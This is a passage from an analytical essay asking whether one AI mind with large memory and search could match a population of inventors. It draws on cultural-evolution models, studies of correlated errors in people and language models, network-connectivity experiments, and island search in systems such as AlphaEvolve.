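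Variety is harder to guarantee than storage, because any mind can think of only a limited range of things to try. *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity* (Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues, 2016) represents this range as a fixed list of possible cultural traits, called the imagination space. In simulations with lists of 50 or 500 traits and between 5 and 250 people, the number of traits in use at first rose roughly in line with population. It then levelled off as the list ran out, which happened at smaller populations when the list was shorter.

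Fogarty and colleagues suggest that something similar may have held back the Neanderthals, although they concede that Neanderthal cognitive capacity is difficult or impossible to assess. In their model everyone has the same list, so it doesn't matter whether one mind or many work through it. If people's lists differed, a population would have more to draw on than any one member. To match the population, a single mind would then need the combined list as well as the combined number of attempts. Even if it remembered every attempt, its attempts might be less varied than those of many people.

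### The cost of relearning

Populations can have a memory too, since people write things down. In the formula, a thousand people who record their best hook benefit from memory as much as one mind does. If they take turns, each starting from the best hook so far, their thousand attempts produce the same gain of 6.7 as one mind working a thousand times as long.

In practice, every newcomer first has to learn what the others know. Fogarty and colleagues found that keeping knowledge can require far fewer people than finding it. When their simulated population shrank from 530 to 30, the number of traits could keep rising if people copied each trait with 70 per cent reliability and could combine the knowledge of two role models. At 50 per cent reliability, the shrinking population could lose traits. A library makes knowledge easier still to keep, but people have to spend time reading the books.

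A second model in Mesoudi's paper quantifies this time. Each person has a lifetime budget of effort and must learn traits in a fixed order, as pupils learn arithmetic before algebra. With his standard settings, the budget is 1,000 units, copying a known trait takes 5, and trying out a new one takes 10 whether or not it works. People copy first and innovate with any effort left. Once there are about 200 traits to learn, copying uses up the whole budget and innovation stops.

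Adding people doesn't raise this limit, but it improves the traits, because each step in the order has 100 alternatives and a larger population is more likely to find the best one. This benefit levelled off at around 100 people when learners could pick the best trait at every step, but continued to around 1,000 when they copied everything from the most successful person.

A learner in this model who never died would never have to copy. About half of the alternatives work, so each new trait would take it about 20 units of effort, and it would gain about 50 traits per 1,000 units. It would pass the limit of 200 traits during its fifth lifetime's worth of effort, while a population of mortals could never pass it at any size. It could keep adding traits indefinitely, though they would be worse on average, because it would keep the first alternative that worked, whereas a hundred people would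 probably find the best one. Mesoudi also considers the case where acquiring traits takes less effort as knowledge grows, for example through inventions such as the printing press. He has to set a minimum effort because otherwise accumulation would continue to infinity.

Not every model has this ceiling. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* points out that a series of other models assume people learn faster when there is more to learn, which it says is sometimes appropriate but not true in general. Learning costs may even be useful. In the simulations of *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, learning costs reduced the amount of culture in large or well-connected populations but increased it in interacting groups under the strongest selection.

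There is some evidence that real inventors face a growing burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Jones (2008) observes that people are born with little knowledge and absorb it at a limited rate. If the stock of knowledge grows, each generation must study longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists have to work in teams.

Jones found signs of all three responses in American patent records. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors working alone became less likely to move between fields. Teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields with more accumulated knowledge. The evidence on age is weaker, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched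 for, and that quarter was not a random sample.

Jones uses the microprocessor to illustrate the effects of specialisation. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to the account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. A defender of the reduction claim can say that three people were necessary only because no one person had learned enough. On this view, much human teamwork compensates for short lives and slow learning, and one mind that knew all the relevant fields could do without that teamwork.

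An AI avoids much of this burden for anything it learned in training, because the developer trains the model once and can then copy it at little cost. All instances of a model share that training, so this is an advantage of AI over people rather than of one AI over many.

Knowledge acquired after training is different, because an instance has to read it in its context. In the sequence of a thousand attempts, the mind reads very little if it consults only its best result so far. But if it keeps a page of notes on every attempt and rereads them all before the next, it will read 999 pages before the last attempt and 499,500 pages altogether. Storing the notes takes little compute, but rereading them can use a lot of search compute that could have gone into more attempts.

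### Whether limits help language-model agents

*TerraLingua* (2026) studies how culture accumulates among language-model agents. The conditions it lists include cognitive limits, pressure to survive, a balance between creativity and survival, and access to what others have made. The first condition appears to conflict with the case for one mind with a large memory, because if limits on individual minds are *necessary* for culture to accumulate, removing them could do harm.

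The paper describes a simulated world in which twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They search for food, exchange messages, reproduce and die after at most 100 time steps. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, which other agents can read and revise. Each run lasts up to 3,000 steps. In the main condition, an agent sees only its present surroundings, its last action and a private memory of about 150 tokens. The experimenters changed one feature at a time, except that agents in the condition with abundant food also had a longer history. They ran each condition five times.

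| Condition | Average length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| History of 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| History of 20 steps and abundant food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Artifacts invisible after creation | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents who could look back over twenty steps died out sooner and wrote less. The paper attributes this to heavier cognitive load and concludes that cultural growth requires agents to store memory in the world instead of expanding their context. The part about external storage is supported by the condition with invisible artifacts, where populations survived longest but their artifacts seldom built on earlier ones. In the main condition, the longest chain of artifacts that built on earlier ones averaged 175 steps.

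The evidence that cognitive limits help is much weaker. It comes from giving longer histories to agents that all ran on one fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and a more capable model might have used the same history well. The added history was also a raw record of recent observations and actions, not a selection of the best results so far, and much of it was probably useless for finding food. Long contexts can make an agent perform worse, but a mind that keeps a good external record and consults only the relevant parts fits the paper's advice fairly well.

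Measuring accumulation is also difficult in a world where agents choose their own goals. Language models rated the novelty of the artifacts and traced their ancestry, and most artifacts received a novelty score of zero. Among agents with abundant food and a longer history, 1.06 per cent of artifacts were highly novel, compared with 0.21 per cent in the main condition. But these agents built less on earlier work, and their longest line of artifacts was 102 steps. The experiment never gave one agent the whole population's computation, so it cannot show whether a single agent with the same notes would have accumulated less.

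## Whether one mind's attempts are independent of each other

One mind can replace the N learners in Henrich's formula only if its luck is independent from one attempt to the next. This condition is hard to meet because people have habits. A toolmaker who is convinced that good hooks are short and thick will carve short, thick hooks all year, and he will explore less with his thousandth hook than a stranger would with a first. How much such habits matter depends on how much of a mind's variation is new on each attempt and on what the mind does with the results.

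### A shared bias plus fresh variation

The simplest way to represent this is to write the result of a mind's attempt number i as

result = m + b + eᵢ.

Here m is the average result of all minds that try the problem. The bias b, which may help or harm, is the same in all of one mind's attempts but differs between minds. The fresh variation eᵢ is new each time. Both b and eᵢ average zero across minds. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and call its square root the standard deviation. The correlation between attempts, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from the common bias:

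ρ = variance of b / (variance of b + variance of e).

If ρ is 0, a mind's attempts are as independent as those of strangers. If ρ is 1, they are all the same.

Suppose the mind makes n guesses at an unknown number and averages them. With a total variance of s², averaging divides the fresh part by n but leaves the bias untouched, so the variance of the average is s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. The average of k separate minds with one guess each has a variance of s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, the number of fully independent searchers that would give the same result:

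effective number for an average = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

However large n is, n guesses are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common bias. When that share is half, a thousand guesses are equivalent to about two independent ones.

The result is different if the mind keeps its best attempt and discards the others. The bias b shifts every attempt equally, so it has no influence on which is best. The expected gain over an average attempt comes entirely from the fresh variation, whose standard deviation is s√(1 − ρ). Therefore

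expected gain from the best of n = √(1 − ρ) × the gain from n independent attempts.

If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand independent attempts is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above average. If the attempts have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with each other, this falls to 2.29, about the same as the expected best of 55 independent attempts. The table gives both effective numbers for a thousand attempts by one mind.

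| ρ | Independent judges, for an average | Independent searchers, for the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 | about 320 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 55 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | about 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | about 4 |

The equivalent number of independent searchers has no upper limit. With ρ = 0.5, a million attempts are still worth only two independent judges, but about 2,000 searchers. If the fresh variation had the long upper tail that Henrich assumed, a thousand attempts would be worth about 130 searchers instead of 55.

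The effective number of searchers also depends on what counts as success. Suppose a problem requires a result at least three standard deviations above average. A thousand independent searchers have a 74 per cent chance of solving it. One mind that makes a thousand attempts with ρ = 0.5 has a 17 per cent chance, about the same as 140 independent searchers, because its attempts share a bias and tend to fail together unless that bias happens to help.

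Measurements on language models show the same dependence. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a panel of 32 models with human annotators on three sets of questions about how sentences relate. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels when judged by how closely its answers matched the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when judged by the diversity of its errors.

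### Why invention is closer to search

Invention resembles the best-of-n case more than the average because an inventor can throw failures away. Someone who makes a thousand fishhooks needs only one good one, which others can then copy, as Henrich's learners do. With an estimate or a verdict, nobody knows which guess is right, so people have to combine the guesses, and any bias the guesses share stays in the combined answer.

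This helps the reduction claim, because studies finding that many AI judges are worth only two independent ones do not show the same for AI inventors. But the calculation is still less favourable to one mind than assuming independence, since it makes a thousand searchers worth only 55 independent ones.

But someone also has to recognise the best attempt. The toolmaker can find his best hook by fishing with all of them. If he judges by eye instead, the conviction that led him to carve short hooks will also lead him to prefer them, and the hook he picks may be no better than a typical one. A mind with no outside test of its attempts must rely on its own verdicts, and repeated verdicts by one mind belong in the first column of the table. The larger effective number for search therefore applies only where testing is reliable.

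### Asking one person again

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Vul and Pashler tested how much accuracy improves when one person guesses twice. They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Then, without warning, they asked the participants to guess again, some immediately and some three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess, and a second guess after three weeks helped about a third as much.

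*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports a much larger test. It analysed three competitions, each held in a different year, in which visitors to a Dutch casino chain guessed the number of objects in a transparent container. In 2013 the container held 12,564 imitation pearls. The closest guess in each competition won €100,000, so people had a reason to try. The competitions produced about 1.2 million guesses, and in each year around 60,000 people guessed more than once.

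Averaging one person's guesses helped only a little. Among people who guessed at least five or ten times, ten guesses by one person were worth between 1.6 and 2.0 guesses by different people, and an unlimited number would have been worth between 1.6 and 2.1. Part of this benefit came from learning, because later guesses tended to be better. When van Dolder and van den Assem combined each person's guesses in random order to remove that effect, an unlimited number was worth only about 1.5 guesses by different people.

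They explain this with the same model of a personal bias plus fresh noise. The limit is 1 + σ²/τ², which equals 1/ρ, where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the bias. A limit of 1.5 means that ρ is about two thirds. If a person's inventive attempts were equally correlated, the best of a thousand would be about as good as the best from 20 independent searchers making one attempt each. This is only an illustration, since guessing at pearls takes seconds and involves far fewer choices than designing a tool.

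The model also includes a bias that everyone shares, which adding people does not reduce. In 2015 the geometric mean of the guesses was 86 per cent too high. Even with 162,275 people taking part, about half of the individual guesses were at least as accurate as the combined guess. So the people in a population are not fully independent searchers either, and comparing one mind with a thousand independent ones exaggerates what a thousand people would contribute.

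One person's guesses are less correlated when more time passes between them. In the casino, the correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when both came at once, but about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. People chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, and a replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment did not find that delay helped. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that even with unlimited time between guesses, one person's guesses would never be worth more than two people's.

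Forgetting is one likely reason for the benefit of guessing again. Van Dolder and van den Assem cite a finding that people with smaller working memories gain more from a second guess, presumably because it depends less on their first. This supports the suspicion that a better memory can reduce variation. Unlike a person, an AI can avoid part of this problem by starting each attempt in an empty context and storing results elsewhere, but any bias from its training remains.

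### Patel and Henrich on AI collective brains

In the 2025 interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Henrich what his theory implied about AI. Patel suggested that if the power of a collective brain depends on the number of people and how well connected they are, billions of AIs in immediate communication should have an enormous collective brain. He said they could copy everything they knew instead of teaching it to each new generation, and could hold so much of the world's knowledge in context at once that humans would look like the isolated Tasmanians by comparison.

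Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, and said he had no strong opinions about how far this would go. But he named three sources of novelty that Patel's system might lack. One is mistakes, since many innovations began when someone copied something incorrectly and the result was better. Another is chance meetings. He described research using phone location data which found that Silicon Valley companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. The third is shocks such as wars, pandemics, economic crises and bad weather, which put new information into a society. Henrich said he would worry about a system that was too homogeneous and had too little such noise.

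In the model, mistakes and chance meetings add new variation, and shocks can also disturb the bias that everyone shares. A crop failure, for example, affects people who were sure the old method was safe as much as those who doubted it. Henrich's list therefore covers two needs, and a system could meet one without the other.

Patel answered that AI developers could create variety on purpose. Suppose a company such as SpaceX works unusually well for reasons nobody can identify. People can't reproduce its culture elsewhere, or even preserve it as employees leave. If the whole company consisted of AIs, its owners could make a thousand exact copies and give each a different engineering problem. They could do the same with rival teams that worked in other ways, and could vary how the board made decisions as well as how the engineers thought. This would allow more faithful copying and a wider range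 of experiments than human history has had.

Henrich found the idea interesting but still worried that an exact copy of a successful organisation may stop working when the world around it changes. He accepted that keeping many different variants could solve this, so the two largely agreed. They did not discuss whether variants that one system makes for itself would differ in the ways that matter.

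### Noise and blind spots

Adding noise deliberately helps a search. Suppose the common bias and the random variation each have a variance of 1, so that ρ = 0.5. Doubling the size of the random variation raises its variance to 4 and lowers ρ to 0.2. If the average attempt gets no worse, this also doubles the expected gain from taking the best of a thousand attempts. To that extent Patel is right, and a machine has an advantage over people because it can set its level of noise.

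The same change has almost no effect on an average. The variance of the average of a thousand attempts rises from 1.001 to 1.004, nearly all of it from the common bias. The lower ρ comes from more noise around a bias that is as large as ever, even though it looks like greater independence.

Even for search, the bell curve overestimates what a single mind can find, because it gives every possible result some chance of occurring. A real mind may have a blind spot that excludes a whole class of solutions. The toolmaker, for example, could carve shell at random into hooks of every shape without ever making a metal one. Suppose solving a problem requires an idea that only one mind in fifty would have, and that any mind with the idea would soon succeed. A single mind then has a 2 per cent chance of success, whether it makes ten attempts or ten million. Among a thousand minds with independent blind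 spots, at least one is almost certain to have the idea.

Patel's variants are more than random noise, since different teams might start from different assumptions. But if the same model writes the list of assumptions to vary, the list may omit whatever the model overlooks. Differently trained models, human suggestions and experiments with surprising results are more promising sources of variety, because they don't have to depend on the original model's judgment of what is worth trying.

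In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 language models for 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the answers formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They found a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, but also found many rarer metaphors and no second group of comparable size. They also object that the original study did not compare the models with people. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large group of people might give much the same answers.

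Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to get more variety by rewording the request, across twelve topics. One version told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to consider what most models would write and choose something else. The answers became much more spread out on a numerical measure of meaning. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers also fell, from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, and about twice as many answers could not be classified. It therefore remains uncertain whether the rewording produced more ideas.

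Numerical estimates allow a cleaner test because they have right answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked models questions that call for a rough calculation, and measured how many powers of ten each answer was off by. In four of the models, they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0.4 to 1.0. The answers within a team of ten became more than four times as spread out, but the error of the team's average changed by about 1 per cent at most. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams made of copies of each, but the mixed team did not beat a team of copies of its best member.

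Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models. Within a model, the answers behaved like a common error on each question plus independent noise, as the simple formula assumes. Using thirty copies of a model instead of one reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent in the median case. These correlations include errors that every model shares, so they are not directly comparable with the ρ of two thirds for casino visitors, which leaves out the crowd's common bias. If we also leave out the errors that every model shares, and assume that all models' errors vary equally, an unlimited number of answers from one model would be worth about (1 − 0.591)/(0.906 − 0.591), or 1.3, different models. The corresponding figure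 for people was about 1.5.

The models in that experiment were fairly small and could not reason at length, so stronger ones might behave differently, but greater ability does not seem to make models more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more, even when the models came from different companies.

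## Why separated searchers can find more than connected ones

Like a shared bias, seeing one another's results makes searchers' attempts more alike. Even searchers who start with quite different ideas mostly drop them for whatever looks best so far. This is harmless in Henrich's model, because skill has only one scale and the best toolmaker's methods are always the best place to start. But some problems have several ways forward, and the one that looks best early on may lead nowhere, so a population can gain by keeping some of its members unaware of the others' results.

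### Two lines of work that belong together

Suppose six boatbuilders can improve the hull of a paddled canoe or the sail of a raft, each in three steps. Each step adds one point to the boat's value, so a finished canoe and a finished sailing raft are worth 3 points each. A sailing canoe, which needs both the finished hull and the finished sail, is worth 10, but nobody has thought of it yet. Each step takes 60 days of one builder's work, and several builders can split that work. Each builder works on the most valuable boat he knows of.

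If all six builders see every result, the first improvement, say a better hull, determines what they all work on. Another hull improvement would give a boat worth 2, while a first attempt at a sail would give one worth only 1, so everybody works on hulls. They finish the canoe after 30 days and stay with it, because any boat with a beginner's sail would be worth less.

If they are divided into three pairs that can't see one another's work, each pair needs 90 days to finish a line. If each pair is equally likely to start on either line, the chance that all three choose the same one is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. Otherwise, the pairs finish both a hull and a sail, and can build the sailing canoe once they meet. With k groups, the chance of covering both lines is 1 − (1/2)^(k−1), which is 50 per cent for two groups and 99.8 per cent for ten.

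Dividing the builders slows them at first. On day 30, when the connected builders have a canoe worth 3, each pair has a boat worth 1. The pairs also duplicate work, spending 540 builder-days on two lines that need only 360. Someone who knew about the sailing canoe in advance would keep all six together to finish the hull by day 30 and the sail by day 60. Division helps the builders only because they don't know which combinations are valuable and always work on whatever is best at the moment.

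### An experiment with the same number of attempts

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, built a task with this structure. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had six ingredients and could mix three at a time, repeats included, which allows 56 mixtures. Every mixture earned a score, and two also gave the player a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Good mixtures with A1 led to A2 and then A3, and those with B1 led to B2 and then B3. The next ingredient on either line required both A3 and B3. The players did not know about this design. They had 72 trials of 25 seconds each, and their pay depended on their total score.

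After every trial, each player in twelve fully connected groups saw what the other five had mixed and how it had scored. In twelve partly connected groups, the players worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials. Then one player at a time joined another pair for three trials and returned to their own pair for three, until all six had made one visit.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
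|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them, and all seven were divided groups. Every group had six people and 432 trials, so the number of people or attempts cannot explain the difference. If division had no effect, all seven successes would occur in divided groups by chance less than once in 400 times.

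The connected groups were ahead at first because players usually took up a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. But these groups produced their best mixtures after only 35 trials on average and then stopped improving, because early mixtures on the other line scored less than the ones they already had. The divided groups overtook them after the visits began.

Five divided groups never found both ingredients. In three of them, all the pairs happened to follow the same line. The one-in-four chance from the boat example predicts three such groups out of twelve, though with so few groups the exact match is partly luck. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines, but they learned from a visit that one line was further ahead, and everyone moved to it. Contact that comes too early can therefore undo the benefit of separation.

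The experimenters designed the task to reward combination, so it shows that division *can* help, but not how often real problems are like this. Copying was also easy, and Derex and Boyd expect that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups would lose more of what they knew, as Henrich's model predicts. Players also gave up part of their earnings when they spent a trial on the weaker line, so a searcher who cared only about the final product would have had more reason to go back and try the other line.

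In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, by contrast, better-connected groups did better on a problem with many local peaks. Derex and Boyd explain that participants in that experiment were looking for the highest point on a map and could jump to any position, so one lucky guess could move a group off a poor peak. In the remedy task, a group can't reach A4 with a lucky guess because it needs A3 and B3 first.

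### How much division helps

Lazer and Friedman had predicted the early lead and the later reversal in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their simulated searchers copied a neighbour who was doing better or, if none was, tried small changes to their own solutions. On problems where a mediocre solution can be better than everything close to it, well-connected searchers did better in the short run and poorly connected ones did better in the long run. On simple problems, where small improvements always lead to the best solution, the slower spread of information among poorly connected searchers had no such benefit.

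In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) simulated 600 people in 1, 5, 10 or 60 equal groups to study how far a population should be divided. Inventions formed a branching tree, with more complex items higher up. People copied what others in their group knew, made more errors when copying complex items, and occasionally visited another group. To improve an item of complexity C, a person had to know at least C^r different items. With r = 1, the items on a person's own branch were enough. With r = 1.6, improving an item of complexity 5 required knowing 13 different items, more than anyone could collect on a single branch.

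With r = 1, the undivided population reached the greatest complexity. With r = 1.3, five groups did best, and with r = 1.6, ten groups did. Sixty groups did badly throughout because each had only ten members, too few to copy a complex item reliably. More frequent visits reduced the benefit of having ten groups by making the groups' knowledge more alike.

That upper limit on division comes from copying errors, which an AI that stores its results exactly doesn't make. A program might therefore do best with far more separate lines of work than a human population of the same size could sustain. But errors can also be useful, as they are in Henrich's model. Derex and colleagues found that when r was only slightly above 1, a few learning errors helped the undivided population, because people who failed to copy an item sometimes started on a different branch.

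Real foragers seem to be partly connected. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the BaYaka, a Central African people who live in scattered camps, use 32 medicinal plants, but researchers found no one who knew all of them.

The best amount of contact also depends on what people want from it. In the model in *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (Smolla and Akçay, 2019), sparse networks preserved many different skills at a low level, while dense ones produced experts in a few. In the model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, extra links always raised the highest level of development but reduced the number of different traits, and the average payoff was greatest at an intermediate number of links. Someone who needs one excellent result from a known line of work therefore has little reason to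 keep the searchers apart.

### Scientists who agree too soon

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, reports a related result from simulations of scientists. A scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments, because misleading evidence is then less likely to persuade everyone to abandon the better option. However, the community also takes longer to settle on an answer.

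Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who have two drugs. The old drug cures half of all patients. The new one cures either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent, and the doctors don't know which. In each round, every doctor gives a batch of patients the drug she currently thinks better, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If n patients take the new drug and s recover, she multiplies the odds that it is the better one by

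(0.501/0.499)^(2s − n).

Results with the old drug don't change a doctor's opinion, because she already knows its cure rate. So if every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one again, and any mistake becomes permanent.

Such mistakes are easy to make when the drugs are so similar. Even if the new drug is better, it will look worse in a batch of 1,000 patients about 46 per cent of the time. When all the doctors see the same unlucky batches, they may all give up on the new drug at once. In a ring, where each doctor sees only two neighbours' results, fewer doctors see any given unlucky batch, so it is more likely that someone will keep testing the new drug.

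Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with other numbers and found that the effect often vanished. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000, a true cure rate of 51 per cent reduced the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points. At 52.5 per cent there was no advantage, which makes sense because a batch then misleads only about 5 per cent of the time. Larger populations also gained less from limited communication. With a hundred doctors and the original cure rate of 50.1 per cent, the fully connected network found the better drug in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20. Limiting communication was worthwhile only when the community was small, the batches were small and the options were almost equally good.

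The effect can also reverse. In a similar model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, each searcher sometimes tries the option that currently looks worse. The ring does better when searchers do this rarely, but the fully connected network does better when they do it often, because the group no longer needs isolation to keep both options under test and everyone can learn from all the data. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore prefer remedies such as stubborn or exploratory researchers, and stricter standards for how much evidence a theory needs. A single mind could adopt either policy without dividing itself.

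Variety is useful only for a time. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or extreme starting beliefs could keep scientists working on different options long enough to find the right one. When he combined the two, the scientists kept disagreeing indefinitely. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise worry that measures to preserve variety in real science may delay agreement on a successful theory.

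*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different aids to group problem solving work by keeping solutions varied until the group reaches consensus. Its examples include sparse networks, errors in communication, and reluctance to change course, the last of which needs no network. The literature therefore supports a weaker conclusion than "scientists should talk less", and Zollman (2025) himself writes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

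### What this means for the reduction claim

Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, simulated Derex and Boyd's task with populations that varied in size and in how connected they were. Larger populations combined the two lines in fewer rounds, but the total number of mixtures they had to try was about the same whatever their size. In this task, then, more people added little besides more attempts, which broadly fits the reduction claim. But less connected populations needed fewer mixtures in total, so the same search compute can produce more or less depending on who sees which results.

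The networks that innovated best also had the most unequal members. Moser and Smaldino compared the best ingredient each agent held when the two lines came together, and found the largest gaps in the sparse networks that reached that point soonest. The agents were equally capable, since they all followed the same rules, but the top performers tended to occupy central positions, where more discoveries reached them. The gaps eventually closed as the ingredients spread. Someone who judged a divided system by its most successful agent might therefore mistake a good position for unusual ability. Removing the weaker agents could also destroy the variety that the top agent's success depended on.

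A mind that holds everything in one memory resembles the fully connected group because each new attempt begins with knowledge of all the earlier ones. If the mind always builds on its best result so far, it will finish the canoe and never make a sail. In the extension of Henrich's model, one mind following this rule gained 6.7 units from a thousand attempts, but that calculation assumed there were no dead ends. When there are, the same rule can leave a searcher stuck, as it did the connected groups in Montpellier.

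### A program that divides its own search

Defenders of the reduction claim have a good reply, which is that one program can keep its lines of work apart by itself. Programmers have done so for decades with a method called island search:

1. The program sets up several separate pools of candidate solutions, the islands, and puts a starting solution in each.
2. It repeatedly picks an island, alters or combines some of that island's better candidates, tests the result and puts it back in the same pool. Candidates compete only with others on their own island.
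3. At long intervals, it copies a few good candidates from one island to another, so that parts which developed separately can come together.
4. From time to time it clears islands that have stopped improving and restarts them, either from the beginning or from a good candidate elsewhere.

The pools correspond to the pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment, and the rare exchanges correspond to the visits between pairs. The experiment had no restarts. They could have rescued the three groups whose pairs all followed the same line, if the new pairs had started without seeing what the others had found.

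AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a version of this method to computer programs. Language models propose changes to existing code, automatic tests score the results, and a database that draws on island search stores promising programs to show the models in later prompts. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, restarted the worse half of its islands every four hours. It deleted all the programs on those islands and gave each one the best program from one of the surviving islands.

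A rule like that can also defeat the purpose of having islands. If some islands had finished the hull while others were halfway through the sail, it would replace the sails with hulls. Applying the rule less often reduces this risk. AlphaEvolve's database also borrows from an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates by kind and keeps the best of each, even when other kinds score higher. A mediocre sail can therefore survive beside an excellent hull until a later candidate uses both.

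All the islands can be stored in a single database. The program keeps everything but shows each attempt only a small part of it. This is hard for people, because an inventor who has seen a colleague's success can't choose to forget it, but easy for an AI, because each attempt can start with an empty context. OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem worked in much this way. But we can't tell how much the separation contributed to such systems' successes without comparing them to an undivided search on the same budget.

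DeepMind had met a related problem in 2019 with AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II. A program that learns only by playing against its current self can cycle through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. It learns to beat its latest strategy, then the replacement, and may end up losing to a strategy it learned to beat long ago. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that included frozen earlier versions and specialised opponents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. The specialists didn't have to be good all-round players to be useful, because they kept using strategies that the main players would otherwise have stopped practising against.

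The reply therefore allows that one system could match a population, but it is incompatible with the version of the reduction claim in which the population's advantage is only more compute. Recommending islands means accepting that the same amount of search compute gives different results depending on whether the attempts share everything or only a little. The islands don't need separate minds, because one language model can supply all the proposals, as long as the problem doesn't require an idea that model would never propose. Whether a program divided this way still counts as one mind is a further question, but its designers have to decide how many lines of work to keep apart, and for how long, just as they would if they were organising a population.

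## When a system containing many searches is still one mind

Island search keeps several lines of work apart inside one program. A defender of the reduction claim can go further and imagine simulating the whole population on one computer. This simulation argument supports the in-principle version of the claim. A computer that can imitate one inventor can run a thousand of them in turn and make the same inventions. It needs a thousand times the computation and storage, and a thousand times as long if it runs each inventor at normal speed. The argument shows that a computer could supply anything that separate bodies add.

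The number of machines is a poor guide to the number of learners. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that successive parts of one conversation with a language model may run on servers in different states, while a single chip may handle several conversations at once. A learner can therefore be spread over several machines or share one with other learners. If one machine runs a thousand separate inventors, they are still a population.

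With language models, the separate part can take up most of the space. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token and uses them to produce later tokens. Llama 3 70B stores about 164,000 numbers per token, by Beckmann and Butlin's figures. A thousand instances with 8,000 tokens of text each would hold about 1,300 billion numbers, nearly nineteen times the 70 billion in the model they share. The machine could save only the text and reread it whenever an instance's turn came, but that would take more computation.

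### A dilemma about internal variation

According to the reduction claim, one mind with enough search, memory and internal variation would match a population. If "internal variation" means separate learners inside the mind, each with its own memories and convictions, the claim is only that a population does as well inside one system as outside it, which is trivial. If it means that a single learner varies its own attempts, the claim is substantial but contestable, because the attempts share that learner's blind spots. If they also share its memory, they tend to follow whichever line of work is ahead.

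A defender can reply that many arrangements lie between these two. Two inventors differ in upbringing, notes, judgment and ambition, and a machine may need to reproduce only some of those differences. One way to find out which ones matter is to remove them one at a time and see whether the inventions stop.

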